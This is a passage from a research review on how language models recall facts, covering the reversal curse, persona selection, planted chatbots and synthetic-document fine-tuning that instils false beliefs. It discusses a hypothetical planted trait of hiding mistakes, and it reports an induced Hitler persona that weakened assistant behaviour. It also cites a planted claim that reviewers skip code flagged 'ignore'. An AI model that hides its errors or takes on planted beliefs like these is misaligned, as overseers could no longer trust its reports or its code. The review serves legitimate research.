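The obscurity explanation overlaps with the order explanation. If people write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer only in articles about her son, his name nearly always comes first, and the model gets little training in predicting it from hers. But a rare name could also cause errors regardless of order, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they don't know what was in the training data.

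GPT-4 still contained the information. The commenter who blamed fine-tuning reported that GPT-4 usually found Pfeiffer's son when first prompted to list famous celebrities and their mothers. It could then recall each pair in the forward direction, from child to mother, and pick out Pfeiffer's son.

A famous name isn't always the easier starting point. Another commenter had asked ChatGPT what work earned Ed Witten a Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal in 1990, it included him among the winners. Text about prizes often gives the prize and the year before the winner, so the name may have been the harder place to start here.

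### What newer models recall

GPT-4's 33% is now mainly of historical interest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model might get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't find it (lost keys).

They define a fact by the order of its two parts in the Wikipedia text. A *direct question* gives the part that comes first and asks for the later one, and a *reverse question* does the opposite, so these match forward and reverse queries. In one of their examples, the direct question asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question *q* eight times, and its grade is the share of correct answers among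 those that another model could mark as right or wrong:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that show it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, typically about 100 words. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question that follows the text. A model *knows* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse, which come without the Wikipedia text.

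By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem for such models is now access rather than storage. The definitions exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once in two tries, but as known only if it succeeds four times out of four. A model that answered each ordinary question correctly 93% of the time would get all four right only 75% of the time if its failures were unrelated.

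The results for separate directions don't have this problem. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about the facts it encoded. All the other models except Gemini-2.5-Flash also did worse on reverse questions. Order therefore still matters in models trained on web-scale corpora, but GPT-5's gap of nine points is much smaller than the drop from 96.7% to almost zero after fine-tuning.

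Thinking, or writing out intermediate reasoning before answering, nearly closed the gap between direct and reverse questions. It raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, leaving a difference of about two points. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. Their evidence is that it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and a far smaller share of those they had not encoded. This fits with the trick of listing celebrities and their mothers, which needs no reverse association.

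The gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But, as with fine-tuned models, a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the question. The result shows that models can use the forward association to answer a reverse question, but it doesn't show whether they have also learned the reverse association.

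The test for encoding has the same limitation. The model only has to continue Wikipedia's text in its original order, so it could count as encoding every fact without having stored any of them in the reverse direction.

### What a nine-point gap can hide

A small average gap is compatible with a severe reversal curse. Suppose that pretraining follows exactly the same rule as fine-tuning. A share *s* of the facts appears in both orders often enough for a model to answer reverse questions as well as direct ones, and it can never reverse the rest. Then

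$$\text{reverse score} = s \times \text{direct score}$$

and GPT-5's scores give *s* = 74 / 82.9, or about 0.89. A total inability to reverse one fact in nine would produce the same average as a slight difficulty with all of them. Applied to the celebrities and their parents, the same calculation gives a share of about one third, which is plausible for facts that people rarely state with the parent first.

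Nobody knows the real share, and the selection of facts probably makes the gap look smaller than it is for an average fact. Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact if either of its questions had more than one answer, which they checked with the help of Google Search. This sensibly removes reverse questions that no one could answer, but it also favours facts that are easy to look up in both directions, and the web pages that make them easy to find are likely to be in the training data. The labels are also imprecise, because an order taken from one Wikipedia article may be the less common one on the rest of the web, which would make the "reverse" question the easier one.

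A better test would use facts that a corpus states in only one order. Berglund and colleagues suggest finding these with an index of the people, places and things mentioned in a model's training data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) had already built such an index for two open models, GPT-J and Bloom, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. Researchers could search it for pairs that appear in only one order, then test the models on them.

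### Rare facts

Anything that depends on a corpus to supply both orders and many wordings should work worst in the long tail, the many facts and figures that the corpus mentions only rarely. Earlier research, including that of Kandpal and colleagues, had established that language models do badly on rare facts, and most researchers put this down to limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues found something different in the strongest models. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. For Gemini-3-Pro the results were as follows, with the last row calculated from the gains they report:

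| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | about 83% | about 96% |

The model could complete nearly all the rare facts in their original context, but often couldn't recall them when asked without it. Smaller models also failed to encode many of the rare facts. Within Google's Gemma-3 family, the share of all facts a model didn't encode fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion.

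This appears to conflict with Chang and colleagues, who argue that some facts are too rare for a model to learn at all. If the gain from one encounter with a fact fades completely before the next, nothing accumulates, however long training goes on. They call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact its *learnability threshold*, and estimate that the smaller batch size made it dozens of times shorter. They inferred the threshold by extrapolating their forgetting curves rather than observing it directly.

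The two results are easier to reconcile if knowledge comes in degrees. A model may have learned a fact well enough to complete it after 100 words of the original article, but not well enough to answer a bare question. What counts as rare also matters, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training data, which gives even a little-read page an advantage over a minor character from an obscure web serial. Calderon and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend beyond fairly prominent facts.

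A model may fail on a rare fact, even one that is easy to find online, because its developers never trained it on a page containing that fact. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model that the Russian search company trained from scratch, gives evidence of such gaps. The developers searched for web pages that would help with questions in their own factual tests. Of the useful pages among the top five results, 41% were missing from their raw data, and their filters had discarded another 24%.

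### Many wordings, some of them written on purpose

Paraphrase dependence is hard to detect in models pretrained on the web. Calderon and colleagues asked each question about a fact in two ways, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more natural. They found no significant difference between the two in 104 statistical comparisons across models, question types, and answers with and without thinking. For these facts, changing the order of a question hurt recall, but rewording it did not. The study tested only two wordings, both plain questions, so it doesn't show that models can use the facts in every other way.

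Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on celebrities whose birth dates it could give correctly 99% of the time, asking it which of two people was born earlier. When it answered immediately, it was right only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and did little better than guessing for those born before 1910. Writing out both dates first solved the problem. Varied text had apparently made the dates easy to recall, but not easy to use without writing them out first.

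The web's variety also isn't all that developers could wish for. Yandex took encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to an early version of one of its factual tests, and continued the pretraining of a model on different versions of them. The rewrites included the same facts in the mouth of a tour guide and in the style of a medieval chronicle. The scores were:

| Text used in continued pretraining | Score |
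|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 59.6% |
| Rewrites only | 61.8% |
| Originals with questions and answers | 62.7% |
| Originals with rewrites | 64.1% |
| Originals, rewrites, and questions and answers | 66.4% |

Rewriting the pages helped, which suggests that their natural variety was not enough. The gain of 6.9 points is modest next to the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% that Allen-Zhu and Li saw in small models trained only on biographies. A model that has already been through most of its pretraining starts with many facts from these pages and a lot of practice answering questions.

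The gains did not carry over directly to full-scale pretraining. In longer runs on a much larger corpus, the model did no better on factual tests than in the short runs, and sometimes did worse. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact becoming a smaller part of the mixture, which fits with Chang and colleagues' account of facts fading between encounters. More passes over the data didn't help. Yandex then generated rewrites for about 30% of its much larger collection of factual web pages, which raised the score on a harder test by about 3 points in a short run. A longer run gained about 5 points, but it included other improvements to the corpus, so the gain can't all be attributed to the rewrites.

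Yandex's examples show that rewriting can change the order of facts as well as the words, though Yandex did not test reverse questions. The original sentence, "Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703", puts the tsar first and the year last. The chronicle version opens with the year, so the model has to predict "Peter" after reading "1703". Yandex adds that Kimi K2, another large model, was also trained on the same knowledge in diverse forms instead of repeated identical text. Some of the variety in recent pretraining corpora therefore comes from paraphrase augmentation, the same technique researchers use to plant a character.

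## Can a model get from a character's traits back to the character?

A model can often identify a famous person or fictional character from clues, but it usually fails when the person or character is obscure. There is less evidence for planted characters. GPT-4o could tell it was supposed to be Pangolin after seeing replies in German, but it couldn't identify two other chatbots that researchers had planted in the same way. Its training data also included sentences that mentioned German before Pangolin, so the success doesn't show that it can reverse a fact.

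### Why persona selection runs from traits to characters

Under the persona selection hypothesis, as Marks and colleagues apply it, developers supply the behaviour and the model has to infer from it a character that fits. Descriptive text, such as an encyclopedia article or the sentence "Pangolin answers in German", usually goes in the opposite direction, from a name to traits.

The original Pangolin experiments mostly tested the easier direction, because the prompt usually named the chatbot. The other direction matters when a model is trained further. Suppose the planted documents said that Pangolin hides its mistakes as well as answering in German, and a developer later fine-tuned the model on ordinary German conversations. If the model can get from German to Pangolin and from Pangolin to hiding mistakes, training on German could make it less honest. Only the first step reverses the order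 of the documents. If the reversal curse blocks that step, training on German won't lead the model to hide mistakes in this way.

Selection may not have to go through a name, though. Someone who writes insecure code on purpose is probably malicious in other ways, and a model can learn this from many texts about malicious people without identifying any of them. Minder and colleagues describe a version of the hypothesis in which post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, so there may be no single character to find. *Story Imprinting* found that habits could pass from story characters to an assistant even though the characters' names kept changing.

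Research on persona vectors also suggests that traits can be selected without names. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a trait, and pushing the state in that direction makes the model show more of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from a model early in pretraining still steered it after post-training. But such a vector represents a trait, not an individual with a particular combination of traits.

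The name matters most when nothing else connects the traits. A novel can show a villain lying in one sentence and stealing in the next, so the model can learn to predict theft from lies directly. If one set of documents describes Pangolin as answering in German and another describes it as hiding its mistakes, only the name connects the two habits. Planted characters may therefore depend more on the step from trait to name than characters from novels do.

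### Restoring a missing name in a novel

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of whether a model can supply a character's name. The researchers used a task they call *name cloze* to find out which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names of people or places. The researchers blanked out the name and asked the model to restore it.

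In one test passage, from *Things Fall Apart*, an unnamed man and his family go to the farm after heavy rain with baskets of seed-yams, hoes and machetes, and begin planting. GPT-4 correctly identified him as "Okonkwo". The test passages contain so few clues that one of the researchers, working without outside help, got none right. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name in the test, would have been right 0.6% of the time.

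GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* book and 72% in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. But these were among its best results. Across whole groups of books, the averages were much lower:

| Books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
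| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Chang, Soni and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was more accurate on books that appear more often on the web. They took short strings of words from ten passages in each book and searched for exact matches on Google and in the Pile, a public collection of training text. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between accuracy and the number of matches was 0.74 for Google and 0.84 for the Pile (1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly). For later books, the correlations were weaker, at 0.37 and 0.21. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the accuracy and the number of copies. Popular books also attract reviews, study guides and pages of quotations, so a model can train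 on parts of a book many times without ever training on the whole text.

Models newer than GPT-4 show the same pattern. *OWL* (2025) also used name cloze, and found high accuracy on well-known titles such as *Of Mice and Men* but almost none on less prominent works. *Memorization* (2025) had Llama 3 models continue books instead of filling in names, and found that they reproduced widely copied books most closely.

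Name cloze shows that a model can supply a character's name when the passage doesn't contain it. It is much weaker evidence that the model can get from traits to a character, partly because a model that has memorised a passage can follow it from the beginning and produce the name where it belongs, which requires no reversal. GPT-4 restored 62% of the names in *Pride and Prejudice*, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that it could almost never produce the sentence before a given one in the same novel.

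The other reason is that the model may only need to recognise the book. If it can tell that a passage comes from a Sherlock Holmes story, "Holmes" is a good guess whatever the passage says about him. GPT-4 seems to have sometimes guessed this way, because its wrong answers were more often names from books it had memorised than from books it hadn't.

Recognising a book can still help a model answer questions about it. Chang, Soni and colleagues also gave the models 250-word passages and asked when each book was first published. GPT-4 was off by 0.6 years on average for the tenth of books it knew best by the name-cloze measure, and by 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. One explanation they offer is that the model identifies the book from the passage and then recalls a fact about it. In persona selection, the model would similarly identify a character from some behaviour and then draw on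 what else it knows about that character.

Novels also give a model practice at predicting names from behaviour. In a biography, the model can often predict later mentions of the subject's name by copying it, but in a novel with a large cast it also has to predict which character is about to act or speak. This is closer to recognition than to recall, since the names have already appeared in the text, but training still rewards the model for connecting a name with what that person does. A set of documents about one chatbot doesn't provide this practice.

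A more direct test would describe a character in new words and ask for the name. *GraphLit* (2026) describes a similar test, the Character Embedding Benchmark. One task is to choose which of four candidates fits a description of a fictional character in which every mention of the character is masked. Another uses a single sentence, such as "A simple but honest man". These tasks evaluate numerical representations of characters, and because they supply four candidates, they test recognition rather than recall. "A simple but honest man" also fits many characters, so a model's failure to name the intended one wouldn't necessarily be evidence of the reversal curse.

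### From harmless facts to a historical figure

A stricter test uses facts that are harmless and uninformative individually but together identify a person. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life. The answers were in the first person and never gave his name. For example, when asked "Where were you born?", the model learned to say it was born in Austria, near the German border. Other answers covered his favourite music and daily habits. The procedure mostly followed that of an earlier paper on "weird generalisation", in which training on narrow data changes a model's behaviour in areas the data doesn't mention.

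The researchers then asked the model who it was. It identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data, and 99% after five. No single answer in the fine-tuning data identifies him, so the connection between these facts and his name must have come from pretraining. This is a nearly pure case of persona selection, because the model identified the character from his traits alone.

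Berczi and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt of models that had no such fine-tuning. This still tests what the models learned in pretraining, because the prompt contains the clues but not the name. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 showed little sign of the persona with only a few facts. Its rate of identifying as Hitler rose steeply at around six facts and was close to 100% by 15. GPT-4.1's rate levelled off at about 90%.

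The models also began to answer unrelated questions differently. On 38 questions about ethics, daily life and other topics, Llama's automated score for answering like a well-behaved assistant fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. The clues were harmless, but identifying the character led the models to adopt traits that weren't in the clues.

The researchers explain the steep rise with Bayes' rule. Let h be the hypothesis that the speaker is a particular person, and $f_1, \dots, f_k$ the facts. If the facts are independent of each other once the speaker's identity is known, then

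$$\log\frac{P(h \mid f_1,\dots,f_k)}{P(\text{not } h \mid f_1,\dots,f_k)} = \log\frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P(f_i \mid h)}{P(f_i \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose the odds on this person start at 1 to 10,000 and each fact is five times as likely to be true of this person as of anyone else. The probability is still only about 6% after four facts, but it rises to 61% after six and 98% after eight. Steadily accumulating evidence can therefore suddenly change the model's answers.

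Every term in the sum uses a forward probability, the probability of a fact given the person. A coherent reasoner could therefore identify someone from clues while knowing only forward facts. The reversal curse shows that language models don't do this calculation automatically, at least with facts learned in fine-tuning. The steep rise fits the formula, but it doesn't show how the model identifies Hitler. Pretraining text includes many passages that give a fact about him before his name, and a model that had learned these reverse links directly could produce a similar curve.

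### What happens with less famous people

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried the same method on 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Ibn al-Haytham, and five were invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The researchers put up to 32 first-person biographical facts in Llama 3.3's prompt, then asked about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. Another model judged whether the answers fitted the persona:

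| Facts in the prompt | Answers that fitted the persona |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 25.1% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% |

The average was about 50%, but the more famous figures reached 80% to 100% while the more obscure ones stayed at 0%. Name cloze results depend on fame in the same way, but this test doesn't rely on memorised passages.

But some of the zeros may have come from the invented types, since a model can't have read a biography of someone who never existed. If all five invented types scored zero, the ten real figures would average about 76%. We also can't tell from the zeros why a model fails. It might not know enough about an obscure figure, or it might know the facts but be unable to identify the person from them.

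When a system prompt gave the persona's identity, era and style, Llama took on all 15 personas every time. The prompt supplied much of what the model needed, so this doesn't prove that it knew the obscure figures well enough. Fine-tuning on conversations in character also reached 98.4%, but the researchers kept the system prompt when they tested those models, so neither result is evidence about whether a model can get from traits to a name.

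The type of evidence matters as well as the person's fame. When Berczi and colleagues put 32 facts about Lincoln, Washington or Franklin Roosevelt in the prompt, Llama gave answers related to US presidents 40% to 60% of the time. But up to 90 examples involving old bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes produced almost no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the method needs a coherent character who is well represented in pretraining. However, fine-tuning on old bird names can change the persona, so the failure of the same kind of examples in a prompt doesn't prove that the model can't get from the trait to a persona.

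Models may also treat the facts in the prompt as a puzzle. A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment with 15 facts reported that Llama sometimes replied that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues had seen the same thing, and agreed that models given facts in the prompt are largely role-playing. The result is still just as relevant to whether a model can identify the person, because solving the puzzle requires the same connection from clues to a name. But it doesn't show how deeply the model adopts that character.

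Sturgeon and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on in-character conversations changed what Llama said much more than what it treated as true. When a user challenged false beliefs from the persona's era, the fine-tuned models maintained them only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true beliefs. They suggest that this kind of fine-tuning "merely points" the model "at a character it already contains". If that's right, a character from pretraining has an advantage over a planted one, because the model has already learned the character and only has to be cued to use it.

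### From sample replies to a planted chatbot

Imran and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for planted characters. Besides Pangolin, they planted two other chatbots. Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", always incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They expanded five handwritten questions and answers per chatbot to 300, then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini once on this data.

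To get sample replies without revealing any names, the researchers had a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset while following each behaviour. They kept only the replies that showed the behaviour clearly. For Axolotl, at least 90% of the words had to begin with a vowel. They then put some of these questions and answers in the fine-tuned model's prompt, as though it had written the answers itself, and asked for its name and how it behaves.

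This task is harder than an ordinary reverse query because the prompt doesn't describe the behaviour. The model has to recognise what the replies have in common and then connect that behaviour with a name.

GPT-4o could identify Pangolin from its habit of replying in German. It called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no sample replies, and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more German replies. With the German replies, it gave the next most common name, Axolotl, less than 1% of the time. The replies therefore raised the odds of its giving the name Pangolin from about even to at least 5 to 1, which is a real effect but a much smaller one than it looks from the 84% alone.

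The other results were mostly negative. GPT-4o didn't reliably name Albatross or Axolotl, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, as one would expect if getting from behaviour to name is the hard step. But the sample replies were in the prompt, so a model could describe the behaviour from them without using anything it had learned about the chatbots.

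Imran and colleagues suggest that "Pangolin" may be easier to produce because it takes two tokens after a space, whereas the other names take three. They note that this wouldn't explain why the model also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'. The behaviours also differ in how easy they are to spot. A German answer to an English question stands out within a few words. Ordinary English has many words that begin with vowels, so Axolotl's habit becomes clear only over a longer reply. Albatross's wrong answers could be unintentional mistakes, and a model can detect them only if it has learned the right answers.

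### What the training pairs contained

The Pangolin result's relevance to the reversal curse depends on which comes first in the training data, the chatbot's name or its behaviour. The appendix prints one example for each chatbot. In the Albatross example, the question names the chatbot and the answer describes its behaviour. The Pangolin question is which chatbot suits users who want responses in German, and the Axolotl question is whom to talk to for responses full of words beginning with vowels. Both are answered with the chatbot's name.

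These two examples train the model to predict the name after reading about the behaviour, even if the loss covers only the answers, because the name is in the answer. For such pairs, "which chatbot replies in German?" is a forward query, so GPT-4o's success with Pangolin does not contradict the reversal curse.

The failures don't demonstrate the reversal curse either. Axolotl's training data also included at least one pair with the behaviour first, and the model still couldn't name Axolotl reliably. The model may have seen too few such pairs, or it may have failed to recognise Axolotl's habit in the sample replies. Imran and colleagues don't report how many of each chatbot's 300 pairs put the behaviour first, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

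The training order also affects how to interpret the two mechanisms that Imran and colleagues propose. In the first, the model silently works out a description of the behaviour and then looks up the matching name. That lookup needs a link from description to name, which the behaviour-first pairs could have provided. In the second, training gives the name and the description similar internal representations, so German replies activate both. If training on a fact in only one order were enough to do this, the reversal curse would be hard to explain, because similarity is symmetrical. The second mechanism is more plausible if it requires training in both orders.

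The researchers suggest that questions requiring extra steps could distinguish the two explanations. If the model can identify which chatbot would *not* have given these replies, or determine whether the one that did is named after an amphibian, similar representations alone can't explain its answers.

### Training a model towards a planted character

The second experiment by Imran and colleagues is closer to persona selection during training. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one that had previously learned the descriptions of all three chatbots and one that had not, to behave more and more like Axolotl over seven stages. In the first stage, 30% to 40% of the words in the training replies began with vowels. This rose to 40% to 50% in the next stage, and so on up to at least 90%. Each stage had 50 replies, none of which mentioned Axolotl or described its habit.

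The version trained on the descriptions learned the habit faster. After four stages, about half the words in its replies began with vowels, while the other version took seven stages to reach that level. Descriptions that a model has already learned may therefore make a matching behaviour easier to train, though GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. In the film-review experiment with Pangolin, descriptions similarly helped reinforcement learning find a rewarded habit.

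It is less clear that the model learned faster because it had identified itself as Axolotl. The researchers asked for its name after every stage. It called itself Pangolin more often after the first stage, which is odd because nothing in the training data was in German. It later mostly stopped giving the other chatbots' names, and from the third stage on it named Axolotl more often than either of them. But its use of Axolotl's name peaked at the second stage and then declined, apart from another peak at the fifth, and by the sixth stage was below its starting level.

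The model's use of words beginning with vowels rose sharply at the fourth stage, when it was already giving Axolotl's name less often than it had two stages earlier. If identifying with Axolotl drove the behaviour, we would expect the two to rise together. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on new data. It could also have lost the ability to state the name while the effect on its behaviour remained. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

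The result would have been more convincing with a better control. The version without descriptions had no preliminary fine-tuning, whereas the version with them had first trained on 900 short answers. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that this training left the model with a bias towards short replies, and they don't know how that affected the results. A model that had learned only about Pangolin and Albatross would have had similar training but no information about Axolotl.

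### Why the two groups are hard to compare

It is tempting to conclude that models can find pretraining characters from their traits but can't find planted ones. The experiments don't support such a simple contrast, because they differ in almost everything else:

| | Planted chatbots | Historical figures | Characters in novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about each one | 300 questions and answers | Unknown, and vast for the most famous | Unknown, but related to copies on the web |
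| Traits before the name | In some pairs, share unknown | Unknown | Common in narrative |
| Clues | Sample replies | First-person facts | A passage from the book |
| Likely answers | Three planted names or the model's usual identity | Anyone the model knows about | Any fictional character |
| Models | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, among others | ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the main study |

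Popularity is the largest difference. The most striking success with a pretraining character involves Hitler, which is one of the easiest possible cases because few people have had more written about them. A minor character in a little-read novel might appear in fewer than 300 passages, and the results for obscure figures and books suggest that a model would rarely identify that character from clues. Pangolin may therefore be a reasonable comparison for someone the web barely mentions, though a poor one for Sherlock Holmes.

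A raw count of mentions would be misleading, and it isn't a measure of popularity. Three hundred short question-and-answer pairs about one habit all repeat a single connection, while three hundred pages that mention a minor character may describe dozens of different events and never state a particular trait twice. The relevant measure for this task is how often the trait comes before the name, which nobody has counted for either group.

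The starting odds also favour the planted chatbot. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" about half the time before it saw any evidence, whereas Llama never took on any of the historical personas without facts in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, reaching Pangolin should therefore take much less evidence than reaching Darwin, who starts at very long odds. That may be why one German reply could be enough for Pangolin but a famous person took six or more facts, so the difference doesn't show that the planted connection was stronger.

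Distinctive traits don't clearly make the planted chatbots easier to identify than historical figures. Replying in German to English questions is rare, and only one of the three chatbots does it. Most facts about a historical figure fit many people, but a long list of them may fit only one. Each planted chatbot has just one habit, so a model that misses or misreads it has no other clue. A fair comparison would need characters with equally informative clues, which the experiments so far weren't designed to provide.

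The models also come from different years and had different post-training, which affects how readily they claim an identity. GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion weights, adopted the Hitler persona less readily than the smaller Llama did, although it may contain just as much information about him. None of the main results comes from a 2026 frontier model that could reason at length before answering. Checking candidates one by one would probably help such a model identify both planted characters and those from pretraining.

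## Do larger and more varied planted corpora remove the limits?

Larger and more varied corpora greatly reduce paraphrase dependence. After training on tens of thousands of varied documents, a model can act on a planted claim in tasks that look nothing like the documents. It is unclear whether this also helps with the reversal curse, because the main tests of planted claims don't separate forward from reverse queries. In some experiments a trait spreads from characters who share no name, so the model may not need to recall a name.

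### From one description to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out a recipe that later studies have adapted. Their aim was to make a model believe something false, for example that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The steps are:

1. Write a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
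2. Extract a set of key facts that summarise the claim.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list the types of document that might naturally mention it.
4. Expand each type into specific ideas for documents.
5. Generate several documents from each idea.
6. Have the language model criticise and revise each document to make it more realistic and consistent.
7. Fine-tune the target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

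For a planted character, the universe context would describe the character's history and habits, and the documents might be reviews, interviews and support pages.

Wang and colleagues mostly used 40,000 documents per claim and fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first reported that the revision step made a large difference. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

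Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a similar pipeline to plant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. A set of 40,000 documents for one claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, came to about 20 million tokens and cost between $16 and $80 to write, depending on the model that wrote them. The researchers also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because of side effects of the training.

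### How much text, and how varied?

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to give answers that fitted the false claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible claims, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on direct questions, while more documents continued to help with absurd claims.

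These numbers are far above the 30 or so paraphrases that let GPT-3 act on descriptions of invented chatbots, but the tasks differ. Most of the false claims contradict something the model learned in pretraining, whereas nothing in pretraining contradicts the claim that Pangolin answers in German.

More documents also meant more training steps, so the researchers ran a second comparison with the number of steps fixed. Using far fewer distinct documents, each repeated many times, did not weaken the more plausible claims, but it did weaken the absurd ones. One absurd claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. The share of answers that fitted this claim fell from 80% with 40,000 distinct documents to 50% with 2,000.

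The most informative experiment for paraphrase dependence kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed how varied they were. The documents ranged from paraphrases of the universe context to many types of document generated from many different prompts. Variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but a large effect on whether it used the claim in its wider reasoning.

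Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their blog posts and textbook chapters. Slocum and colleagues suggest that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its existing knowledge, though their experiment shows the effect without establishing its mechanism.

They also looked at the content and format of the documents:

- *Consistency and directness.* Documents that agreed with the universe context and reinforced it clearly worked much better than vague or inconsistent ones. Realism mattered much less.
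- *Credibility.* Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody at all made no clear difference.
- *Plain exposition.* Text that simply explained the claim did worse than documents with a fictional purpose and format, even with the number of tokens held equal.
- *Conversations.* Dialogues between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, provided that the model trained on both sides. Training only on the assistant's replies, the standard practice, weakened the claim.

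Training on the replies alone may have given a weaker result because ignoring half of each conversation leaves less text to learn from.

### Planted claims that behave like ordinary knowledge

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call *belief depth*, the degree to which a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. (They use "belief" for a pattern of behaviour and internal states, which leaves open whether a model believes things as people do.)

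The first group of tests measures how widely the model applies a planted claim. After planting the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, which requires a baking temperature. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the claim, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Except on the absurd claims, the models usually acted as if the planted claim were true. A model that had learned a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

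This is much better than GPT-3 did on Pangolin, and the training documents did not look like coding tasks or budget estimates. But the tests mostly require the model to combine one planted claim with ordinary knowledge. The hardest Pangolin test, which named only the chatbot's maker, required the model to combine two planted facts from separate documents. A universe context tends to put related facts together, so success on the bakery questions doesn't show that models can now combine planted facts from separate documents.

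The second group of tests challenges the claim. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. Models with planted claims mostly continued to defend them, and often tried to convince Claude that Claude was wrong. A model given the claim only in a persuasive system prompt did well on the bakery questions but often abandoned the claim when challenged.

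*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, always with the relevant fact in the prompt, so that it would learn to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave in during longer arguments. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact resisted better.

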